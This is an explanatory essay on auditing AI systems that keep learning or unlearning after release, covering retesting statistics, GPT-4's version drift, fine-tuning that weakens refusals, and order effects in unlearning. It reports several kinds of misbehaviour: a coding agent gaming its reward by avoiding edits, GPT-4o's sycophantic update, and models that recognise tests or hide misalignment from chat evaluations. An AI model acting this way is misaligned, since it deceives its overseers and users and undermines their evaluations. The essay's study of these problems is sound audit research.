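# Auditing and tracing AI systems that keep learning and unlearning after deployment

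## What does it mean to audit a system that keeps changing?

An audit of an AI system is an independent, evidence-based check of whether the system meets a standard set in advance, such as a law, a technical norm or an ethical guideline. Auditors have long done the same for company accounts and hospitals. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) cites an audit by the news organisation ProPublica of COMPAS, a program that the US justice system uses to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The audit found bias against defendants of colour. Such a finding applies to next year's defendants only if the program still scores people in the same way.

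Many AI systems no longer meet that condition. After release, companies retrain them on new data, adapt them to particular customers, give them a memory, or edit them to remove something. An audit done in March may describe a version that nobody uses in June.

Auditability is the set of properties of a system and its records that let someone check claims about the system. Verma and colleagues count documentation, data traceability and access to logs among these properties. They distinguish auditability from transparency, which means that information about the design and data is available, and from explainability, which means that people can follow how the system reaches its outputs. A neural network whose workings nobody can follow may still be auditable, as long as its operator keeps good records and lets outsiders test it. In practice, records are the weak point, because developers often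 regard documentation as slow and optional. This habit leaves a few gaps in the records of a system updated once a year, but it can leave most versions of a fast-changing system undocumented.

### Three things called tracing

Traceability is the ability to link a behaviour to the updates that led to it. People use the word for three different things. Suppose an insurer's AI assistant refuses a claim.

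- **Lineage** is the record of the data, code and settings that went into the version that refused.
- **Causal attribution** is an estimate of what made the difference: would the assistant have refused if a certain batch of training data had been absent?
- **A decision log** records what the system did: the claim it received, the documents it consulted, its answer, and the version that was running.

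A perfect lineage may list millions of training examples without showing which ones mattered. Similarly, if refusals doubled on a Tuesday, a perfect decision log would record the increase but might not explain it. Attribution could supply the reason, but it depends on lineage because it can only test ingredients that somebody recorded. Two of the properties that Verma and colleagues list, data traceability and access to logs, cover lineage and decision logs but not attribution.

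### How a released system changes

Training a neural network adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit influences the others. For most large language models, the weights then stop changing. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing the weights makes the evaluation useful because users then get the same model that was tested.

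The system state is everything that determines a system's behaviour at a given moment: not just the weights but also the optimiser state (quantities that the training algorithm carries from one step to the next), stored memory, prompts and filters. An update is any change to this state after deployment. Deployed products undergo four main kinds of update.

ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) reports that Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. A new version is the easiest kind of change to audit, because everyone can see from the new name that the old tests need repeating. But the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that companies disclose little about how often they alter the models behind their products.

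**Frequent retraining on usage data.** Cursor makes a code editor with a model called Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains Tab on users' responses to its suggestions. In a simplified version, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If users would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing it is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25, so training pushes the model to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training) and collect the data for the next step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users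 accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

In March 2026 the company described the same approach for Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor can release a new checkpoint as often as every five hours, after testing it for serious regressions. Composer also learned two unwanted behaviours. Cursor had been discarding examples containing invalid tool commands, so training favoured such commands on tasks that the model was likely to fail, because they carried no penalty. Later the model began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it could not be penalised for code it never wrote, and the share of responses containing edits fell. The company's engineers caught the decline through monitoring and changed the reward. To do this they needed to know the reward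 rule, the data filter and the timing of each checkpoint, none of which an outsider could have worked out from the model's answers.

Companies can already adapt a model's weights to their own needs, but few products yet do this for individual users. Vertex AI, Google's platform for building AI applications, lets companies tune Gemini models by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small sets of trainable weights to a base model whose own weights stay fixed. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this to sticking notes in a cookbook. A start-up called Trajectory automates more of the process. Its customers connect an openly available model to their work applications, and the platform retrains the model on the feedback. Inc. Russia lists Harvey and Rogo among these customers and says they use the platform for contract analysis and company valuation. In *When AI Models Can Continually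 Learn*, the law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) points out that if such adaptation reached individuals, there would be at least as many models as users. An audit of the base model would then describe only the model from which all the versions in use were adapted.

**Stored memory with fixed weights.** Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT remembers details about its users, and that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code takes notes on their preferences through a feature called "auto memory". The weights stay fixed. Software places the stored text in the context window, which is the text the model reads before it answers. This can still change the model's behaviour, and a test run with an empty memory may miss the change. This kind of update is easier to manage because an operator can undo it by deleting any stored document that causes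 harm. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative sees no equally reliable remedy for harmful patterns in the weights.

These kinds combine. Cursor states that Composer 2.5 starts from Kimi K2.5, an open checkpoint published by Moonshot, so part of Composer's lineage is in another company's files.

### Does any general-purpose model learn from ordinary use?

In December 2025 Wilf-Townsend wrote that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that could update itself through everyday use. Evidence from 2026 suggests that this was still true. Pathways AI's essay *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, published after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that summer, describes today's agents as learning through text files that software feeds into their context. It presents an agent whose weights change every night as a vision of the future. On 27 October 2026 Google Research's *The sleep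 framework* still described deployed language models as "largely static".

In February 2026 Elon Musk announced that Grok 4.2, a model from his company xAI, would improve every week based on real-world usage and feedback. Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026), a shop's blog post, reports the announcement without independently checking it. If the claim is true, Grok would be in the same class as Tab and Composer, with xAI retraining the model in batches and releasing the result, rather than the model changing during a conversation.

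Researchers are working on that stronger form. MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* presents SEAL, a method in which a language model writes its own training examples from new information and then updates its weights on them. Google's Titans design keeps the core model frozen while a small memory module changes its own weights as it runs. Its successor, HOPE, had between 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and a roboticist quoted in *Transformer* thought it was far from ready for anything beyond toy tasks. As of late 2026, the evidence suggests that narrow products learn from use in cycles of hours while general-purpose models appear not to, though companies publish too little about their updates to be sure.

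### Learning, forgetting and unlearning

Continual learning means training a model on data that arrive over time, without starting from scratch. Its classic problem is catastrophic forgetting, the unintended loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. Researchers first saw this in very small networks more than 35 years ago. It happens because a network stores what it has learned across the same weights that later training changes. Those weights also store the ability to refuse dangerous requests, with nothing separate protecting it, so the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that a model might lose its safety training like any other skill. Developers reduce forgetting by mixing old data with the new, or by confining changes to a small add-on such as LoRA.

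How much forgetting an auditor finds in a model depends partly on how its training is divided into tasks. In *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) trained a small "student" network to copy a "teacher" network whose weights drifted slowly along a path. They divided the same path into coarser or finer tasks while holding the amount of computation constant. With finer divisions, the student did worse on stretches that differed from the final task and better on stretches that resembled it, even early ones. Reversing the order of the tasks reversed the pattern. These were toy networks, but auditors face the same problem, because someone has to decide where a training episode (one bounded period of training on a given set of data or interactions) begins and ends. Cursor's checkpoints provide a convenient boundary every few hours. If a model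 changed with every conversation, someone would have to choose what counts as an episode before an auditor could determine which one caused a given behavior.

Machine unlearning means deliberately removing either data or a behaviour from a model. Removing data means changing the model so that certain records no longer influence it, for instance because a person has exercised a legal right to deletion. The records to remove form the forget set, and those to keep form the retain set. The natural standard for comparison is the retrained reference model, which is the model that training without the forget set would have produced. Removing a behaviour means making the model stop doing something, or lose the ability to do it, whatever data the behaviour came from.

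Achieving one aim does not ensure the other. A model may lose every trace of one person's letters and still give bad advice that it also learned from a thousand other letters. It may also stop giving the advice while the letters continue to influence it. The behavioural aim also has no obvious standard for success, because a retrained reference model can show the unwanted behaviour too.

### A notation for change

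One line describes every update so far:

S_t = U_t(S_{t−1}, D_t, r_t)

S_t is the system state after update number *t*. U_t is the update rule, meaning the training or unlearning procedure with all its settings. D_t is the data of the episode, and r_t is the randomness involved, such as the order in which the examples happened to arrive. Korte and colleagues write the learner in a similar way, as a function of its starting point and of the earlier data it had access to. For Tab, leaving aside the refinements that Cursor adds, the rule is a small step on the weights θ:

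θ_t = θ_{t−1} + η · average of [R(x, a) · ∇ log π(a | x, θ_{t−1})]

Here *x* is the code on the user's screen, *a* is the model's action, π is the probability the model gave that action, R is the reward, and η is the step size. The gradient ∇ gives the direction in the weights that makes *a* more likely. The update moves the weights in that direction if the suggestion is rewarded and in the opposite direction if it is rejected.

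Writing out two updates in full gives S_2 = U_2(U_1(S_0, D_1, r_1), D_2, r_2). The second episode starts from the result of the first, so the same data will generally have a different effect on a model with a different past, and swapping two episodes will generally produce a different system. In products that learn from use, the data also depends on earlier updates. Tab's formula holds only if the suggestions come from the model being updated, which is why Cursor releases each checkpoint before taking the next step. D_2 then records how people responded to S_1, so it would have been different without the first episode.

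### The claims assistant

In a hypothetical case that combines these elements, an insurer buys a general-purpose model and sets it up as an assistant that drafts decisions on claims. The assistant then goes through four training and unlearning steps, which make up its task sequence.

| Step | What happens | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The insurer releases the assistant with its own prompts and filters | S_0 |
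| Learn A | It trains the assistant on old files about injuries in car accidents, which include doctors' letters | S_1 |
| Learn B | It trains the assistant on water damage in homes, using staff corrections to the assistant's own drafts | S_2 |
| Unlearn A | It tries to remove A, for two reasons: it had no right to train on the letters, and the assistant has begun to offer less money to claimants without a lawyer | S_3 |
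| Learn C | It trains the assistant on travel claims | S_4 |

The letters require removing data, and the low offers require removing a behaviour. Some weeks after the last step, a woman with a flooded kitchen and no lawyer receives a suspiciously low offer. The unlearning may have failed. It may have worked only on car accidents, after the habit had already passed into B through drafts that the staff corrected too lightly. Training on C may have revived a habit that the unlearning had only suppressed, or the travel files may have taught it again. The offer may also be correct. An auditor called in at this point has four questions.

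1. **What is it now?** Which state produced the offer, and how does that state treat claimants with and without lawyers? Test results for S_2 do not settle this.
2. **What changed?** Which updates separate the present state from the last one that anybody examined, and what went into each? This is a matter of lineage, and the insurer can answer only if it kept the records at the time.
3. **Why did it change?** Would the offer have been higher without A, without C, or without the particular order in which they came?
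4. **Is the removed thing gone?** For the letters, the comparison is with an assistant that never trained on them. For the low offers, the auditor needs evidence that the habit is absent and will not return with the next update.

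## Why does a passed test say less after each update?

Suppose the insurer had tested S_2, the claims assistant after its training on water damage, on 3,000 random claims of the kind it handles and had found no unfair offers. If the tests are independent and the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of finding no unfair offers is (1 − *p*)^3000, which is about 5% when *p* = 0.1%. The insurer can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that S_2 makes an unfair offer on fewer than about one claim in a thousand.

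This says something about S_3 only if somebody can limit how far the update moved the system. Suppose the update changes the outcome on at most a fraction δ of claims. The failure rate can then rise by at most δ, and after *k* such updates:

p_{2+k} ≤ p_2 + kδ

If each update adds at most δ = 0.05 percentage points, the ceiling rises from 0.1% to 0.15% after one update and to 5.1% after a hundred. Without a limit on δ, the old test guarantees nothing about the updated system. Most updates may well be mild, but the 3,000 test results are not evidence of that.

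The insurer could instead run 3,000 new tests on every version. A version that fails on 0.1% of claims has a 5% chance of passing them all, so about five out of a hundred such versions would pass. To hold the 0.1% bound for all hundred versions with the same 5% risk of error overall, the insurer can divide that risk equally, which leaves 0.05% for each. Solving 0.999^n = 0.0005 gives about 7,600 tests per version, or 760,000 in total. At Composer's fastest pace, one checkpoint every five hours, a hundred versions take about three weeks. A full year would bring about 1,750 versions and require about 10,500 tests for each, or more than 18 million in total. The number of tests per version grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of versions, so most of the increase in the total comes from having more versions to test.

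### Using the same questions again

The calculation assumes that the test questions had no influence on the system, which is true the first time the insurer runs the test. But suppose the insurer finds two failures, retrains the assistant until they disappear, and runs the same 3,000 claims again. A clean result now shows that the assistant handles those 3,000 claims, but the insurer can no longer infer from it that the assistant handles the rest of its work.

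Choosing a version by its test results also makes the test set less reliable, even if nobody trains on it. Suppose the insurer builds 20 candidate versions, each with a failure rate of 0.1% and a 5% chance of passing the test, and releases the first one that passes. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. An auditor who sees only the released version's result would need to know how many candidates were tested.

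For comparing two versions, however, reusing the same questions works better than writing fresh ones, because differences between questions cancel out. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses this paired design. It first compares two samples of answers from one unchanged model to measure how much apparent change is just noise. In the two small open models tested, most of the noise came from the models' own variability rather than the AI judge scoring the answers, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would. With a modest number of questions, the method reliably detects shifts of a few percentage points, which is useful for spotting a large change but far too coarse for measuring a failure rate of one in a thousand. An operator who wants both measurements needs a fixed set of questions for comparing versions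 and a supply of new ones for estimating the failure rate.

### GPT-4 in March and in June

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known measurement of change between versions. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, on identical questions. One of its eight tasks was to say whether a number is prime, for 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but GPT-4 had largely stopped providing it by June, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. In June it called almost 99% of the numbers composite, which scores about 50% on an evenly split set whether or not the model can identify primes.

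Many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that they had confused capability, what a model can do, with behaviour, what it does with a particular prompt. Capabilities come mostly from pre-training, the long and expensive first stage. Fine-tuning, the cheaper training that follows, mainly shifts behaviour, and companies repeat it regularly. The first version of the study had tested GPT-4 only on primes. The essay reported a test that added composite numbers, in which GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June, and argued that neither version did the arithmetic.

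The study's revised figures do not fully support this, since the March version scored well above chance on the mixed set. The choice of composites may explain the gap. The essay's composites had no factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random. Many of theirs were therefore even or ended in 5, and the March version easily recognised those as composite.

The critics' distinction fits the programming results better. On 50 problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran unedited fell from 52% to 10%, apparently because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. When Chen and colleagues removed the marks, the share of working programs rose between versions, from 52% to 70%. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very hard to say whether either model was improving or declining in general.

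This critique matters less for an auditor than it did for the headlines, because safety tests measure behaviour, which did change. A product that fed code written by GPT-4 straight into another program would have broken in June, however capable the model was. The two models also changed in opposite directions. On 100 sensitive questions that they should have declined, GPT-4 answered 21% in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 2% to 8%. A 2026 experiment cited by Kaplan suggests that unannounced change continues. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

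### The update that passed its checks

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which at the time had 500 million users a week. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday the 27th the company had seen the problem and changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

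OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks that the update had gone through.

| Check before release | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Test sets for maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good results |
| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the new version |
| Safety evaluations | Little about sycophancy, as they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users |
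| Hands-on testing by in-house experts | Some found the behaviour slightly "off" |
| Evaluation of sycophancy | None, because the release process did not include one |

OpenAI weighed the experts' unease against the good numbers and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would add tests for sycophancy and let behavioural problems block a release.

In its early assessment, OpenAI attributed the problem to a combination of changes in the update, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Outsiders lack the data to confirm this account. If it is right, testing each change separately does not bound the effect of combining them, so the δ in the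 formula above has to describe the whole update.

### Harmless training, weaker refusals

OpenAI had deliberately changed what it rewarded. Refusals can also weaken when a developer trains a model on something unrelated to safety.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, a widely used collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions, and GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 5. After one pass through the data, the share of replies with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Mixing 250 to 1,000 examples of refusals into the data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's share only to about 20%.

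In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) confirmed the effect and showed how much it varies. They trained two small open models on Alpaca and on Dolly, a similar collection, after removing every question related to safety. All four combinations of model and data became substantially more willing to fulfil the 440 unsafe requests in a benchmark called SORRY-Bench. But the same model, trained on the same data with the same settings, fulfilled either 73% or 82% of them depending on the random seed, the number that fixes the chance element r_t, so two insurers could follow the same procedure and end up with noticeably different assistants.

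Fraser and colleagues also trained a model on its own answers to the same questions. Its safety fell only slightly, which suggests that the damage comes from new content or a new format rather than from training itself.

The results from 2026 are mixed. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets and checked their safety after each of five passes. Safety generally dropped in the first two passes and then recovered. The two larger models, with 8 billion parameters each, finished about as safe as they had started, and only the smallest model became more harmful on average. However, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety after training one of those larger models, Llama-3.1-8B, on one of the same datasets, a set of school mathematics problems.

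Differences in measurement may explain part of this disagreement. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the verdict could change with the benchmark and the judge. After training on multiple-choice questions, some of their models replied to dangerous requests with a single letter. The automated judge marked many of these replies unsafe, even though they gave no help with the request.

*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports higher figures for speech models, where training on harmless recordings raised the success rate of attacks from single digits to as much as 87.12%. That number comes from recordings selected with a proximity filter, so it does not describe typical use. More tellingly, the trained models could still detect a harmful request but no longer refused it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly proposes that harmless training disrupts a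 mechanism near the output that carries out refusals. Other researchers blame a few unusual examples, overly aggressive training settings, or the geometry of the weights. Until they agree, a developer cannot reliably tell from a dataset whether it will weaken refusals, and has to test the trained model.

Developers also have to test the fine-tuned version of a model. *SafeTune* (2026) points out that the damage is in that version, so the original maker's safety report on the base model cannot reveal it. Apart from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the models in these experiments are small and open, and the results may not carry over to the largest models.

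Even a test of the right version can miss the change if one setting differs. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning switched on, the model's answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training data was harmful, and the shift appeared only at 90%. With reasoning switched off, the same weights produced steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money. This changes the system state without any training and could expose a problem that every earlier test had missed.

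### When the users cannot see what changed

A claims handler who works with the assistant every day also tests it informally. Over several months she learns that its offers for old kitchens are too low, so she raises them. If an update then fixes the error and nobody tells her, she keeps raising the offers and the insurer overpays.

The philosopher Joshua Hatherley named this kind of problem update opacity in 2025. It occurs when expert users cannot tell why a system's current version gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) treats it as a failure to give people information they can use, and describes three ways it can happen. The operator may never have recorded what changed. The record may exist but be out of the user's reach, for instance in another department's technical files. Or the user may have the record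 but be unable to apply it, because it is too technical or because she has two minutes per claim.

A steady average score can hide changes in individual answers. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy on questions from the US medical licensing exam fell only modestly, from 86.6% in March to 82.4% in June. Yet 12.2% of its answers had changed, because the new version corrected some old errors and made new ones. A doctor who had learned which of the March version's answers to distrust would have had to learn this again for the June version.

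Ferrario and Hatherley think announcing every update would not help much, since users would soon be overwhelmed by notices about changes that do not affect them. Stopping all updates would leave the system out of date. They propose notifying people only when a change crosses a threshold that matters for their work, even if the system still meets its legal requirements. They concede that there is no single method for setting these thresholds. Someone has to set them for each use, for example by deciding how much the offers must change before a claims handler is notified. It has not yet been shown in practice that people would read the notices and act on them.

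### Is frequent retesting enough?

Testing again after every update is largely the right remedy for systems that change in separate releases, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative accepts, but the same tests will miss the same problems each time. OpenAI tested its April update but had no test for the problem that emerged. The tests also have to cover whatever the operator removed from the system earlier, because later training can bring it back.

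Testing every version this thoroughly takes a lot of time. If an expert needs two minutes to judge one draft decision, 7,600 tests take about 250 hours, and a hundred versions would occupy one person for about 15 years. The insurer could accept a looser bound, since showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes only about 760 tests per version. It could also have an AI judge mark the tests, but the judge's mistakes would affect the results. A judge that wrongly flags one fair offer in a hundred would report about 76 failures in 7,600 tests of a flawless assistant. If the judge missed half of the unfair offers, the lowest failure rate that a clean result could rule out would double. Automated retesting is therefore practical for catching large changes, but showing that rare failures stay rare across hundreds of versions still takes a lot of work.

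Retesting has a different problem when a system learns from its use, because the system may also learn from the tests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that such a system could learn to pass evaluations instead of learning to be safe. For example, it might learn to recognise the formal phrasing and systematic probing that mark an evaluation, and become more cautious only when it sees them. This warning is an argument, not an observation of a deployed product, but experiments make it plausible. Hua and colleagues (2025), cited by Kaplan, trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test.

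An operator can keep test questions out of the training data by copying the system's current state, switching off learning in the copy, and testing the copy. But the results describe that copy, and the deployed system keeps updating during the tests. If the tests take a day and the system updates every five hours, the results arrive four or five versions late.

The indirect route, through the developers, is harder to close. When a test reveals a fault, they adjust the data or the reward until the fault no longer shows, as Cursor's engineers did after Composer began avoiding risky edits. This is reasonable, but the next result on that test is weaker evidence because they worked towards passing it. In an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), which Kaplan also describes, a model became misaligned after learning to cheat on its training rewards. Further safety training on chat-style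 prompts made it look well behaved in chat evaluations, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent. An insurer that corrects its assistant after each round of tests therefore needs some questions that nobody involved in the training has seen, and has to replace them once their results have influenced an update.

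## What happens when learning and unlearning alternate?

The claims assistant learned A and then B. The insurer then tried to remove A and trained the assistant on C. Tests can show how each version behaves. But to judge the removal, the insurer has to compare S_3 with an assistant that never learned A, and nobody built that assistant.

A model with a single number shows why this comparison is awkward. The number starts at 0, and each training episode moves it halfway to that episode's target. Episode A's target is 4, and episode B's is 8.

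- A then B: 0 → 2 → 5
- B then A: 0 → 4 → 4

The results differ even though the data and the update rule are the same and there is no randomness. The final number is a quarter of the first target plus half of the second, so whichever target comes last counts twice as much as the other.

Suppose the insurer now wants to remove A. Training on B alone gives 4, so 4 is the retrained reference for both orders. The first model is at 5, and the second is already at 4. The obvious method is to reverse one A step. An A step moves the number halfway towards 4, so a step that ends at *w* must have started at 2*w* − 4. Reversing it correctly leaves the second model at 4, but moves the first from 5 to 6, further from the reference, because B has since carried the number past A's target of 4. Reversing again gives 8, and then 12, doubling the gap between the two models each time.

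### The same training in four orders

Korte and colleagues saw effects of task order in their toy networks. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, looked for them in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and added a final unlearning step. They trained five Llama and Qwen base models in four stages: general instructions, facts about invented authors, school mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. They made four versions of each model by placing the refusals first, second, third or last and keeping the other stages in the same order. They then applied unlearning to the refusals in every version. Few developers would want to remove refusals, but doing so let the researchers see how a model's training history affects unlearning.

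The experiments used gradient ascent, which moves the weights in the direction that makes the unwanted answers less likely, and two gentler variants of it. All three methods use only the forget set, the examples to be unlearned. In Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of the refusals by 14.9 when the model had learned them first, by 7.2 and 8.2 when it had learned them second or third, and by only 2.9 when it had learned them last. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method in the published table, refusals were hardest to remove when the model had learned them last, although the paper's text gives the count as 14. In Qwen2.5-14B, gradient ascent made refusals more likely when the model had learned them last.

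The damage to other abilities also depended on the order. In the two largest models, the effect of unlearning on school mathematics accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points between versions. Differences between the four versions before the unlearning explain part of this spread. But in two of the Llama models, Yu and colleagues found pairs of versions that gave nearly identical predictions beforehand and still diverged during the unlearning.

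In a smaller experiment, the researchers tested whether the order of training affects how deep the forgetting goes. They taught Llama-3.2-3B three answers to each of 40 unsafe prompts, a refusal and two differently worded harmful answers, in varying order. They then unlearned one of the harmful wordings. In four of the six orders, the model dropped that wording and kept the other. In the remaining two, both became less likely than the refusal. The insurer could therefore remove the low offers in the wording its test uses and still find them in another, depending on the training order, which the unlearning method does not take into account.

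### What would the assistant have been without A?

The usual goal of unlearning is to match the retrained reference model. With only A and B, the one-number model has one such reference after A is removed. Adding a third episode, C, with the target 16 creates two references, because training on B and then C gives 10, while training on C and then B gives 8. The insurer knows which order it used, but someone who receives only the finished model does not.

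The data raise a harder problem, because B consists of corrections to drafts by S_1, which had already learned A. "The model that training without A would have produced" can therefore mean two things:

- **Replaying the records.** The insurer trains a new assistant on the corrections that staff actually made, although they answer drafts this assistant would never have written.
- **Replaying the history.** Staff correct a new set of drafts, written by an assistant that never saw A. This takes as long as it did the first time and produces a different set of data.

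Only the first is practical for most operators, and an auditor can repeat it if the insurer kept the corrections. But it sets a low standard, since the retrained assistant may learn to make low offers again from drafts that staff corrected too lightly.

### Can unlearning match retraining?

Yu and colleagues argue that even a clear reference is out of reach for methods like theirs if the method ignores the training order. They count an unlearned model as equivalent to its reference if the average squared difference between the two models' predictions on a test set is at most some tolerance ε. Their proof concerns gradient ascent in linear regression with more weights than the data can pin down. Training has two stages, and each stage fits its own data while a penalty keeps the weights close to where the previous stage left them. Two models go through the stages in opposite orders and then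 unlearn the same forget set. After enough unlearning steps *t*, the distance *d* between their predictions satisfies

d_t ≥ c · (1 + ρ)^(2t)

where *c* and ρ are positive numbers that depend on the data, the step size and the initial difference between the models. In the one-number model ρ is 1, which is why the gap doubles and the squared gap quadruples. If both models were within ε of the same reference, they would be within 4ε of each other. Once they are further apart than that, at least one of them has missed the target.

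This result proves less than the paper's title suggests. Gradient ascent on a squared error has no natural stopping point, so any two models that differ along the relevant directions will eventually diverge. Practitioners avoid this by stopping after a few steps. The researchers ran their language-model experiments partly for this reason, and the versions still diverged within a few steps. They compared the versions only with one another, not with a retrained model. But because the other three stages kept their order, all four versions have the same retrained model as their reference, so very different outcomes cannot all match it. Small differences would prove less, since retraining twice with different random seeds also gives different models.

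A simple example supports the broader claim. Suppose a second company trains the one-number model on data with the target 12 and then on A, which moves the number from 0 to 6 and then to 5. The insurer's model, trained on A and then B, also ends at 5. Without A, the second company's model would be at 6 and the insurer's at 4. A rule that uses only the current number and A's data would make the same correction to both models, so it would get at least one of them wrong. A real network has billions of weights, and two histories will almost never produce exactly the same ones. The weights might therefore, in principle, reveal enough of the history to choose the right correction, but none of the three methods tested tries to do this.

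Yu and colleagues conclude that an unlearning method can have at most two of three properties: working without knowledge of the training order, matching retraining, and needing only the forget set. Their result doesn't cover methods that also use retained data, prepare for deletion during training, or come with a formal guarantee. The limit is less of a problem for the insurer, which has its own files and can record its own training order. It is a bigger problem for a company that adapts another developer's model, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5, and later has to remove something the original developer put in.

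### Removed tasks that come back

So far, the unlearning has come last, but the insurer's assistant went on to learn C. *An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning* (Adhikari, Kumaravelu and Srijith, 2025) tested how such later training affects an earlier removal. It applied six existing unlearning methods to an image classifier that learned one task after another and kept a small store of old examples to limit forgetting. In the longest test, the classifier received 30 requests to learn or unlearn tasks, each covering ten kinds of object from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs.

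Adhikari and colleagues followed Task 0, which the classifier learned at the second request. The third request was to unlearn a different task, Task 3, and accuracy on Task 0 fell sharply under all six methods. It partly recovered when the next task arrived, because examples of Task 0 were still in the store. Much later, the classifier was asked to unlearn Task 0 itself, and the researchers deleted its examples. The sequence ended with several new tasks, and accuracy on Task 0 rose again under every method except one that had already ruined the classifier. Since the Task 0 examples were gone, this recovery must have come from the new tasks. The researchers attribute it to the new tasks' similarity to Task 0.

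Their own system, UnCLe, is built around a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network. Each task has a short code of 32 numbers. The hypernetwork H, with its own weights φ, turns the code *e* into a complete image classifier for that task. To learn a new task, UnCLe adjusts φ and the new code so as to minimise

(error on the new task) + β · (average squared change in the weights generated for earlier tasks)

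The second term prevents catastrophic forgetting, and β sets its strength. To unlearn a task *f*, UnCLe adjusts φ so as to minimise

γ · (average squared distance between H(e_f) and random noise) + (average squared change in the weights generated for the other tasks)

After up to 100 such adjustments, the code for *f* produces a classifier that can only guess. The system needs no stored images for this because it works on the generated weights. The table gives the results for the 30 requests, averaged over three runs. Guessing scores 10%. "Spill" is the average change in accuracy on other tasks caused by an unlearning request. "Relapse" is the change in a removed task's accuracy between its removal and the end of the sequence.

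| Method | Accuracy on kept tasks | Accuracy on removed tasks | Spill | Relapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnCLe | 55.2% | 10.0% | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| SalUn (changes only the weights that the forget set affects most) | 58.4% | 36.0% | 5.1 | 7.2 |
| BadTeacher (imitates an untrained network on the forget set) | 52.8% | 15.7% | 9.3 | 8.7 |
| SCRUB (trains the model to disagree with its former self on the forget set) | 19.5% | 10.0% | 9.5 | 0.7 |

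SCRUB has the lowest relapse because its classifier had mostly stopped working. The relapse score is also hard to interpret on its own because it counts falls in accuracy as well as rises. On a set of scrambled handwritten digits, UnCLe had a relapse of 8.7, worse than three of the six other methods, even though accuracy on its removed tasks ended exactly at chance. That accuracy was probably above or below chance just after the removals and moved to chance later.

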